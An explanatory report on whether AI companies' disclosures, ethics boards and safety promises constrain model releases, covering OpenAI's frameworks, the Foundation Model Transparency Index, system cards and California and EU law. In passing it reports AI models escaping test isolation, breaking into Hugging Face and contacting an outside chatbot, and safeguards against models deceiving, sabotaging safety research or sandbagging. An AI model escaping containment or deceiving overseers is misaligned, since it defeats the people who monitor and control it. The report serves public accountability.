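# Corporate transparency and ethics boards in AI companies: whether they constrain developers

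## How disclosure, ethics boards and promises could change a release decision

Developers of advanced AI, the companies that train models and decide whether to release them, largely govern themselves. They typically publish some information about each model, maintain one or more groups that review their products for safety or ethics, and make public promises about how they will test and release them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, all do some version of this. Most of these practices began voluntarily, but laws in California and the European Union now require some of them.

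Supporters hope that disclosure, ethics boards and promises restrain companies under heavy pressure to ship, while critics suspect that they are mostly publicity. The two sides disagree about whether these practices ever constrain a company, meaning that they lead it to act differently, to its own disadvantage. The natural place to look for such a constraint is the decision to offer a model to customers or the public, delay it, restrict it or withhold it.

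### From training to release

OpenAI sets out its procedure in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A safety framework like this one is a company's written policy that ties levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. OpenAI's covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. The details date from April 2025, and OpenAI was rewriting them by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

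Before a release, OpenAI staff run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. Reaching a preset score on a test suggests that the model may have reached a capability threshold, the level of ability at which OpenAI has committed to stronger safeguards. In cybersecurity, a "High" model can, for example, automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A "Critical" one can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws across many hardened systems without human help. Staff send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from several departments. The panel decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for deeper work such as laboratory studies or attack exercises by human experts.

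For a model that reaches High, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It sets out how severe harm could occur, what would prevent it, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. The panel can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or propose safer conditions. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. Executives can also decide without the panel. They appoint its chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The board of directors' Safety and Security Committee sits above the executives. OpenAI says company leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. The board may reverse a decision. OpenAI then publishes the test results and its reasons for releasing the model, with redactions where it thinks them necessary. It usually does this in a system card, which reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards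 (some companies call it a model card).

Critical models face a stricter rule. The 2025 text called for OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level. The rule had its first real case on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards.

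Public release is also no longer the only decision that calls for a safety review. In November 2026 OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, use by staff, and release to outsiders. A Japanese news account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes a safety review before each move from one stage to the next. A model that staff are using can already reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. A board that first sees the model when the company considers public release therefore sees it only after it has had this access.

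### Where each mechanism can act

Disclosure comes last in this sequence, but expecting it can change earlier decisions. Staff who know that a test result will appear in a system card have a reason to run the test properly, and executives have a reason to fix whatever would look bad when published. OpenAI also allows disclosure inside the company. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, which makes it harder to overrule the group quietly. In November 2026 the company went further and let four research organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) evaluate its models and monitoring from the inside, under terms described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

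A company can promise a capability threshold, which is a test result that should trigger stronger safeguards. Most of the promise's value comes from setting the threshold before anyone knows how much money a particular model would make, since the same executives might choose a more convenient one with a finished product in front of them.

An ethics board reviews a company's products or conduct on ethical or safety grounds. It acts in the middle of a release decision, and its influence depends on its powers. The weakest is the right to be informed. Next is advisory power, the right to be heard without the right to delay or stop anything. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has only advisory power, although it is central to the procedure. The same is true of the Frontier Risk Council, an advisory group of cyber defenders that OpenAI planned in December 2025 (Coulton, 2025, in *OpenAI*). A board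 with the power to delay a release can insist on more testing, and even a short delay costs sales. A board with a veto can stop a release even when management wants it. The strongest power is to remove the chief executive, which normally belongs to the board of directors. It is also the clumsiest, because directors can hardly dismiss someone over every disputed test result.

Many real boards have little or no power over decisions. *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort, 2024) covers eight review boards, mostly in health care and finance. Three of the eight had no power to make decisions.

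### Designing a board

An ethics board's influence depends only partly on its formal power. *How to design an AI ethics board*, by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, discusses five choices a company faces when it sets up a board.

An ethics board might advise the directors, oversee releases, help to assess risks, review how the company manages risk in general, interpret its ethical principles, or give whistleblowers someone to talk to. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a board with enough power could "veto or at least delay" releases. They also warn that adding a reviewer may lead other teams to check less carefully, because they assume that the board will catch what they miss.

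An external ethics board is more independent than an internal one but gets less information. It is a separate entity with a contract, so management cannot simply reassign its members, but they depend on what the company chooses to show them. Management can dissolve an internal board at will. An external board's contract gives it limited power, because if the company ignores the board, a court will usually award compensation rather than order the company to comply. Rights written into the company's charter, or attached to a special class of shares, are easier to enforce.

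An ethics board's independence depends heavily on who appoints its first members and who can remove them. A board whose members choose their own successors is harder for the company to steer, provided the company cannot dismiss members over decisions it dislikes. Decision rules can also limit a board's influence. If a board needs a very large majority to act, it does nothing by default, and if only the company can call a meeting, the board may not meet before executives decide on a release.

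The last choice is what resources to give the board. A company that pays its board year by year can threaten to stop, which is why Meta funded the trust behind its Oversight Board, a body that rules on Facebook and Instagram posts, several years ahead. The board also needs information, which management can withhold, send late or bury in a long document. Members of a board without legal power can still attract publicity by publishing their objections or resigning. Nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, the maker of Taser weapons, resigned in 2022.

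### Telling a constraint from a coincidence

Suppose a company has a board, a framework and a system card, and it delays a model. Did any of them matter? Three questions help to settle it:

1. Would the company otherwise have acted differently?
2. Did the change cost it something?
3. Did this mechanism cause the change, rather than a law, a lawsuit, an incident or a commercial motive?

OpenAI's pause in August 2026 concerned training rather than release, but it shows how hard it can be to attribute a company's restraint to a board or promise. The company stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release, and put its largest training run on hold. It also began monitoring its riskiest work, which added about 20% to the computing cost of the work covered, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new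 AI safety monitoring*. In July, OpenAI's models had escaped their isolation during a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Fortune (2026) presented the pause as a response to that break-in. Anthropic, which also had a published safety policy, did not pause. It argued that its safeguards already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, as Axios reported. The comparison suggests that the break-in was the main cause of OpenAI's pause, although two companies provide only limited evidence.

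Outsiders can check OpenAI's response to a September incident against its own rule only because the company disclosed both the rule and the timings. Fortune reported that, under procedures OpenAI announced in August, staff who could not dismiss an alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes were to pause the run at once. On 20 September an agent in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to OpenAI's account, as 日本時事新聞 relayed it, monitors caught this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and staff stopped the work after two and a half hours. That appears slower than the rule allowed.

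As legislation spreads, it becomes harder to tell whether a company's promises or the law changed a release decision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but OpenAI wrote it to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. If the company now withholds a model on those grounds, the law may be the reason.

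### When a promise is worth keeping

A toy model shows how these mechanisms might work on a company that cares only about money. Let D be the cost of keeping a promise, q the chance that outsiders notice a breach, and R the loss to the company if they do. The company keeps its promise when

D < q × R

In an invented example, a company has promised to hold back any model that fails a certain safety test until it fixes the fault. Its new model fails, and the repair will take six weeks. Each week of delay costs $5 million in sales, so D is $30 million. If the company broke its promise and the public found out, it would lose $100 million as customers and staff left, but the chance of that is only 20%. The expected loss from breaking the promise is therefore $20 million, which is less than D, and the company ships the faulty model.

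Disclosure raises q, the chance of discovery. If outside assessors raise it to 50%, the expected loss becomes $50 million and the company waits. Law raises R, the loss from discovery. A $100 million fine would double R, so even at the old 20% chance of discovery the expected loss would be $40 million and the company would wait. If a rival then announces a competing product, so that each week of delay costs $10 million, D, the cost of delay, rises to $60 million. Neither the assessors nor the fine alone would then make the company wait, but both together would, because the expected loss would be $100 million.

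A veto instead takes the choice away from whoever bears D. Members of an independent board do not lose the six weeks of sales. But if executives appoint them, pay them or can abolish the board, the members also bear some of D, because they fear losing their seats.

The model omits several possibilities. Executives may care about the harm itself. The company might also have delayed a faulty product without any promise, to avoid losing customers, in which case the promise did not constrain it. And a company can rewrite a promise as well as keep or break it. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI first had to judge that doing so would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. In the model, such a clause lowers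 R, because an announced adjustment does not break the promise, while the duty to announce it raises q to nearly 1.

### The case for voluntary measures, and the charge of ethics washing

A law can raise R directly, but promises can be made sooner and can draw on developers' expertise. In a 2026 policy statement, OpenAI backed mandatory national rules but also said that it would build common standards with other developers "with or without government support". Expertise matters because the people who train a model see its failures first. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. The company was still working out what such a document should contain, and a legislature would have struggled to specify one any sooner.

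Voluntary rules are also useful because they are flexible and can serve as drafts for binding ones. OpenAI's voluntary 2025 framework defined a Critical cyber capability, and the company reused that definition almost word for word for the top risk tier in the document it wrote to satisfy Californian and European rules.

Critics respond by accusing companies of ethics washing, which means advertising principles, boards and reports to look responsible without changing their conduct. Even within the field, three of the 17 practitioners whom Hadley and colleagues interviewed in 2023 thought that "responsible AI" might be a buzzword or a marketing ploy, although the researchers had deliberately sought out people likely to take part in such work. The researchers also noted that large technology companies had announced responsible-AI teams with fanfare and later dismantled them. Flexibility looks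 worse in this light, because a company can weaken its rules as quickly as it can improve them.

The toy model can represent the charge of ethics washing if we add the goodwill that a company earns by making a promise. Suppose this goodwill is worth $25 million, and executives expect from the start that keeping the promise will mean a $30 million delay. With a 20% chance of discovery, making the promise and then breaking it brings in $25 million against an expected loss of $20 million, so ethics washing is profitable. With a 50% chance of discovery, it loses money. Keeping the promise also loses money, because the delay costs $5 million more than the goodwill is worth. A company that cares only about money would then promise nothing, or promise something too vague to break. Closer scrutiny can therefore lead companies to make fewer promises, even as it makes those promises more reliable.

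## What developers disclose: the Foundation Model Transparency Index

Disclosure can hold a developer to its promises only if the developer publishes enough for outsiders to notice a breach. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is one of the few multi-year attempts to measure how much developers publish. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model that companies can build many products on, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. In 2023, 2024 and 2025, researchers at Stanford and other universities scored the companies that make these models.

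### How a company earns a point

A company's score is the number of points it earns on 100 equally weighted yes-or-no questions, called indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) groups the latest indicators by stages of a model's life. Thirty-four "upstream" indicators cover what went into the model, such as data, computing power and money. Thirty cover the model itself, including its abilities, its risks and how the company releases it. The other 36, "downstream", cover what happens afterwards, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules on use.

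One upstream indicator covers how much data the company trained its model on. To earn the point, the company must give a figure in a suitable unit, with separate figures for text, images and so on. Heavily rounded figures are acceptable, such as "4 trillion tokens" (a token is a word or a piece of one). IBM reported 12 trillion tokens and got the point, according to the *IBM Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, the research centre that runs the index. OpenAI gave no figure and did not get the point, according to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*.

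Vague answers also score zero. Another indicator covers how a company acquires its data. OpenAI replied that it used "diverse datasets", including public information from the internet, information from partners, and material from users and trainers. The researchers found this too unclear to earn the point. IBM earned it by naming four methods: reusing public datasets, crawling the web, buying licences, and generating artificial data with other models.

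For the 2025 edition, the team asked 23 companies to each submit a report answering all 100 questions about its flagship model. Seven agreed: IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025). The researchers wrote the reports for six more companies that they thought too important to leave out: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. They used only what these companies had already published, and an AI agent searched for anything they had missed. Two researchers then scored each answer separately. They agreed 89% of the time and settled the rest by discussion.

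Companies could contest their scores by correcting a mistake, clarifying an answer or disclosing something new. Each received its draft report and had a week to send a first response, and many followed up with long email exchanges and video calls. On average, companies revised their answers on 19 indicators, and scores rose by almost 10 points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points. The final score therefore partly measures how much work a company was willing to put into responding.

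IBM, which ranked first in 2025, and Google are both partners of the Stanford centre that runs the index. Wan and colleagues disclose this and say it did not affect the results. Readers can partly check this claim, because the centre publishes each company's answers and the reason for every score.

### Three editions

The ten companies in the first edition, in October 2023, averaged 37 points. Meta led with 54. Fortune (2023) reported scores of 48 for OpenAI, 40 for Google, 36 for Anthropic and 12 for Amazon. The average rose to 58 across 14 companies in May 2024, then fell to just under 41 across 13 in December 2025.

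The 2025 scores varied widely. IBM got 95, the highest score in any edition. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, got 72, and AI21 Labs got 66. Anthropic was next, 20 points lower at 46, followed by Google (41), Amazon (39), OpenAI (35), DeepSeek (32), Meta (31) and Alibaba (26). Mistral, a French developer, got 18. The image company Midjourney and Elon Musk's xAI tied for last place with 14. Meta had scored 60 the year before, and Mistral had scored 55.

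Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) announced these results. The title is defensible, but the 17-point fall exaggerates the decline, mostly because the two averages cover different companies. The four companies added in 2025 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged under 22, while the five that had dropped out since 2024 had averaged more than 60. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell from about 55 to 49, roughly a third of the headline figure.

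Even those six points are hard to interpret, because the indicators changed too. Only nine of the 100 are unchanged. The researchers wrote 55 new ones and reworked the other 36, often to make them stricter. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point for describing its model as capable of "text generation". Now it must name the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. Other changes made points easier to get. A company now has to name only its five largest data sources of each kind, and it can usually earn a point by explaining that a contract forbids disclosure.

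The index's method of gathering evidence also changed twice. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information. In 2024 every company wrote its own report, and in 2025 only about half did. Companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 scored about twice as high as the others. They can add facts they had never published, though they may also be more open to begin with. Mistral's fall is therefore hard to interpret, since it wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025. Its flagship also changed from a model that anyone could download to one that Mistral kept to itself. Meta's fall is better evidence of growing secrecy, since Meta wrote its own report both years. It published a technical report for Llama 2 but none for Llama 4.

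### What the scores can still show

Six companies appear in all three editions. All six gained points in 2024 and lost points in 2025, but over the whole period they moved in different directions:

| Company | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 66 | +41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 39 | +27 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 46 | +10 |
| Google | 40 | 41 | +1 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 35 | −13 |
| Meta | 54 | 31 | −23 |

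The six developers averaged 36 in 2023 and 43 in 2025. Nearly all of the gain came from AI21 Labs, because the other five averaged 38 both times. These scores show little sign that large developers as a group became more secretive, particularly since many of the questions got harder.

Their order did change, and it is a safer guide than their scores because all the companies in an edition face the same questions. Meta and OpenAI went from the most open of the six in 2023 to the least open in 2025. Anthropic rose from fourth to second, even though the researchers had to write its 2025 report, which probably lowered its score. Amazon also rose, but this is weaker evidence of greater openness because its 2023 model was still in private preview, as Fortune noted, so the company had fewer outside users to inform.

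The clearest evidence of growing secrecy is that companies have stopped disclosing specific facts they used to publish. In 2024, AI21 Labs said that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, and OpenAI named Microsoft as its supplier of computing power. Neither answered the same question in 2025. Meta disclosed the type and number of chips it used for Llama 2, but only the type for Llama 4. A company could keep answering, as IBM did when it reported 2.5 trillion tokens in Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024) and 12 trillion a year later, under almost identical wording.

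No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026; Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) is the journal version of the 2025 edition. The latest scores therefore describe the flagship models of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, and it is unclear how the same companies would score now.

### What companies withhold, and why

Companies disclose least about training data. In 2025 they earned on average 15% of the points for basic facts about it, such as its size and the languages it contains. They earned 26% for computing power, 25% for how much people use the model and what they use it for, and 29% for the model's wider impact, including who its users are. They earned 69% for release practices and rules on acceptable use.

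No company disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used to measure its model's abilities. Training on the test questions inflates a model's score, so outsiders cannot tell how much the published results are worth. Only IBM named the sources of the data it licenses, although the press has reported many licensing deals. IBM (about $10 million) and Writer ($7–8 million) were the only companies to disclose what their models cost to build. Developers were most secretive about the models that probably took the most computing power to train.

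Companies most readily cite competition as their reason for not disclosing information. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic answered that the information was proprietary and that it was protecting its competitive advantages and intellectual property. Amazon acknowledged that it did not disclose the information for 33 indicators. Google argued more specifically that a figure for computing power, combined with a description of the model's design and training data, could help competitors work out its methods. It also said that details about training data could help attackers poison that data by planting harmful material in it.

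Wan and colleagues suggest that companies may also withhold information to avoid legal liability. Several developers face copyright suits over their training data, and a list of sources would help the plaintiffs. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. Publishing a model's risks could also expose a company to lawsuits from people the model later harms. This may help explain why 12 of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, while only four tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out.

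Competition is a plausible reason for secrecy among the largest developers. IBM earned every upstream point and still sells its models, so a company can do business without secrecy, but a rival presumably has less to learn from a $10 million model than from one at the frontier. Security is weaker as a general excuse. Eight of the 13 companies, including Google and Anthropic, described how they protect their models from theft, and Wan and colleagues think companies can do this in the detail the index requires with little or no loss of security.

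Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September 2026 that the company wanted "to really overcommunicate and be extremely transparent", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the public deserved to know what was going on. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, replied that they could start by publishing the computing power behind each model. Companies already know this number, so they would not need a new reporting system. Google's objection would still apply, but the index asks for the number to only one significant figure.

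### Why sellers to businesses disclose more

The three highest scorers in 2025 all sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues classified companies by whether they offered a consumer app, a paid interface for other firms' software (an API), or both. The four that offered only an API (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) averaged 68. The seven that offered both, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, averaged 30. Meta and Midjourney, which the researchers counted as consumer companies, averaged about 23. The gap was widest on upstream matters, where the API-only companies earned around five times as many points as the rest.

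A likely explanation is that business customers ask for this information. A bank that builds a service on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it wants to know whether the training data included pirated books and whether the model gives biased answers. Few people who use a chatbot at home would choose one on that basis. IBM uses openness as a selling point. In IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*, a company researcher said IBM had always sold its models by showing customers "how the sausage is made", though IBM's staff also cited ethical reasons. IBM also offers business customers some protection against intellectual-property claims, so it has its own reason to track where its data came from.

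The comparison is flawed because all four business sellers wrote their own reports and most of the other companies did not. But the three others that did, Google, OpenAI and Meta, averaged 36, still far below the business sellers' 68. A more serious problem is that four companies are very few, and one of them, Amazon, scored only 39. One company that refused to take part in 2025 also argued that this kind of transparency was inappropriate for a business that sells to other businesses.

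If the explanation is right, IBM's score of 95 is poor evidence that disclosure constrains developers. A constraint has to require a company to act against its own interests in some way, and IBM expects its openness to win customers.

### Whether being scored changes behaviour

In Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's leaders, hoped that comparison with competitors would motivate companies to improve.

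The index at first seemed to make companies disclose more. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 indicators as the first edition had six months earlier, and the average score rose by 21 points. Much of the rise came from information that companies had never published before. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and every company that had also taken part in 2023 disclosed some. New information accounted for about half of the points scored by AI21 Labs, Writer and the German developer Aleph Alpha.

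The index very probably caused these disclosures, since they first appeared in reports that companies wrote for it. Some companies set up internal procedures for preparing the reports. It is less clear whether companies gave up much by disclosing this information. Several simply clarified that they had not paid people to create training data, or explained how they enforced their usage rules. Others revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used, the kind of information that Google now calls a trade secret.

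The effect partly faded. The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. Companies also risked little by refusing. The researchers scored six of the companies that wrote no report, but the rest were not scored and so could not receive a low score.

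The index still had some influence on the companies that remained. In 2025, some described their protections against model theft for the first time because the index asked about them, although they had promised the White House in 2023 to put such protections in place. Five of the largest developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one, which would fit weak reputational pressure. That explanation is only a guess, though, since five companies with similar businesses might well disclose similar things anyway.

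All of these changes concern what companies publish. Wan and colleagues do not describe any company that delayed a model, restricted it or made it safer in order to score better.

### Openness and safety

A company can earn points for disclosing that it does nothing about an issue, because the index is designed to measure whether the public has the information. For example, one indicator covers how a company detects text or images that its model has produced, which would help to expose fakes. IBM disclosed that it had no such mechanism for its Granite models, and it got the point. Such disclosures are useful because customers and critics can object to what is missing, but they do not make the model any safer.

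The index also gives a company a point for describing an ethics board or similar body that reviews its models before release, or for saying that it has none. IBM got the point for its AI Ethics Board, which gives feedback before a release, and OpenAI got it for its Safety Advisory Group. The researchers give companies a sample answer describing a board whose recommendations "are not binding", and a board with a veto would earn the same point.

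Equal weighting also makes the total score misleading as a measure of safety. A company gets as much credit for disclosing the water it used in training as for publishing a test of the model's risks. Writer beat Anthropic by 26 points and OpenAI by 37, partly because it earned every point on the indicators about computing power, where the other two earned none. But Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed more about risks and safeguards. Each earned 60% of the points on the indicators about risks and 80% on those about safeguards built into the model, while Writer earned 40% on both.

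*AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) suggests that companies should instead start by asking who needs a piece of information and what decision it would inform. (Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which publishes its own disclosure recommendations, and Allison-Hope advises it.) A handful of the index's 100 indicators are the most relevant to deciding whether to release a model. Seven of the 13 companies disclosed the level of risk they would consider unacceptable. Three companies (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published tests of how well their safeguards worked. Only IBM released enough detail for outsiders to repeat its risk tests, and no company did so for its safeguard tests.

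## Safety reports on new models and who checks them

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how open a company is in general. The main source of information about a particular release is the system card, which several developers have promised to publish with each important model. How much that promise constrains them depends on when the card appears, what it must include, and whether outsiders can check it.

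### What a system card contains

Google researchers proposed "model cards" in 2019 as short documents stating what a model was for and how well it worked for different groups of people. Today's versions also cover dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), a fairly typical example, accompanied a coding model released on 5 February 2026 and opens with the model's ratings under the company's safety framework. OpenAI treated the model as High in biology and cybersecurity, but not in AI self-improvement. It was the first model the company had treated as High in cybersecurity. The card then describes tests and safeguards. One safeguard let users choose, for each project, which websites the model could reach, because internet access carries risks such as leaked passwords and prompt injection (hidden instructions in a web page that hijack the model).

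Safety reports on new models, or system cards, have no common template. Mowshowitz points out in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* that OpenAI published far fewer words and test results for GPT-5.3-Codex than Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out the same day with a 212-page card. Each company picks the tests, decides which scores count as dangerous and chooses what to leave out. Companies have also generally decided which models need a card. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one in April 2025, saying it was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable.

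Companies may review and edit even the parts of a safety report that outsiders write. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, drafted a summary of its findings for the system card of Claude Mythos 5.1. METR (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could then review and edit the text before METR signed off on it.

### Two late reports: Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, at first to paying subscribers and software developers, and opened it to free users within a week. Google did not publish a model card until 16 April, 22 days after launch. The card was six pages long and contained little about dangerous capabilities. Google published a fuller version at the end of the month.

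Critics said Google had broken its promises. In 2023 it had promised the White House that it would publish safety reports on significant new models, and in 2024 it had made a similar pledge at a summit in Seoul. Google said in April 2025 that the March version was an "experimental" release and that it would publish a model card when the model became generally available. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaching the Seoul pledge. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks, some by outside testers.

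Google may well have done the tests on time, but outsiders could not tell. Calling the release experimental is a weak defence when the public could use the model for free. At least one result was worth knowing early. Google disclosed in its June 2025 technical report that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning level for cyberattacks, which meant that a successor might soon reach the capability threshold. Google said it had sped up its work on safeguards in response, so the test seems to have changed the company's plans. The public learned of the result only after the model was in wide use.

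Google published model cards more promptly afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, released in August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro, released in November, both had them at launch, and Google also published a separate report on Gemini 3 Pro's dangerous capabilities. The criticism may have helped, but the European disclosure duties that took effect in August 2025 are at least as good an explanation.

Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report on 9 July 2025, a day after an earlier version of Grok praised Hitler on the social network X. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the lack of a report. An adviser to xAI said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but xAI did not publish a model card until 20 August, six weeks after launch.

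Both companies released their models before the reports were ready, and neither visibly lost much by publishing late. Anyone could see that the reports were missing, so q, the chance of discovery in the toy model, was close to 1. R, the loss from discovery, must therefore have been small.

### When disclosure became law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Such a company must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report summarising its assessment of catastrophic risks and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people,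 or does over $1 billion in damage. The company may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why. The law also prohibits misleading statements about compliance (Fortune, 2026).

A large developer that published its report six weeks late, as xAI did, would now violate SB 53. Google's defence that its model was "experimental" would probably fail too. The law exempts access that a company grants mainly to develop or evaluate a model, and a consumer app would be hard to describe that way.

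The penalty is modest, though, at a maximum of $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek it. In the earlier invented example, where each week of delay cost $5 million, the maximum equals about a day and a half of lost sales. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that the legislature weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. An earlier draft would have required independent audits from 2030, but the final law does not.

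In the European Union, the AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 describes one way to meet them. The code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign it still have to obey the Act. For the most powerful models, a signatory writes a safety framework and sends the EU's AI Office a report on each model, normally before it goes on the market. In the report, the company has to explain why it considers the risks acceptable. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions, such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused to sign.

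In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $300 million. But the public sees less than in California, because the full reports go to the regulator. Companies have to publish only summaries, and only where publication would help to assess or reduce the risks.

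Both systems largely let the company decide how much risk is acceptable, so a company that can be fined for breaching its own framework has a reason to write a less demanding one. OpenAI published its legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, calls it a watered-down version of the older Preparedness Framework. For example, the older text provides for outside evaluations and tests of safeguards, while the newer one says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input".

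### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The release of GPT-5.3-Codex was an early test of California's SB 53, which obliges a company to follow its published framework. Within a week, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating the law, Fortune reported. According to the group, OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models with High cyber capability, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their true abilities. The group said OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High but did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before release.

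OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, although it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It pointed to the system card, where it had tried to clarify that it intended the extra safeguards only for models that combine High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal for a long time without supervision. OpenAI did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy.

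OpenAI's reading of its rule is possible, but the company explained it only in the document that accompanied the release, which defeats much of the purpose of setting a rule in advance. SB 53 lets companies amend their frameworks if they publish the change and justify it within 30 days, so much depends on whether OpenAI was explaining its rule or changing it. The law gives outsiders no way to force an answer, and they have to persuade the attorney general to act.

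No ruling, fine or settlement over GPT-5.3-Codex seems to have followed by early December 2026. The California attorney general sued OpenAI in November over a different matter. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit came after the Hugging Face break-in, which SB 53 did not cover, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under the law, a loss of control is reportable only if someone dies or is physically injured. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the break-in (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

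In September 2026, the Midas Project also accused OpenAI of releasing Astra models without publishing the risk assessments it had promised, including one for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This complaint should be easier to settle, since it depends on whether a document exists rather than on what a sentence means.

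### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Outsiders can usually tell whether a safety report is late or missing, but checking its accuracy requires access to evidence that the company controls.

Anthropic's periodic risk reports are a good test because the company has given METR private versions to review. Each report covers several months and many models, including some unreleased ones. The second, published in August 2026, ran to 186 pages and included embarrassing material. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) highlights one example, an eleven-month gap in an automated filter against chemical and biological misuse that the company had previously failed to notice. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was initially sceptical of these reports but concluded that Anthropic was revealing a good deal it did not have to.

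However, the public version was more reassuring than the private one about how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. Publicly, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped it up significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its safety policy treats a doubling of progress through AI as a warning threshold. Brinsa (2026) compares the two versions in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the private one, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. Using numbers from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

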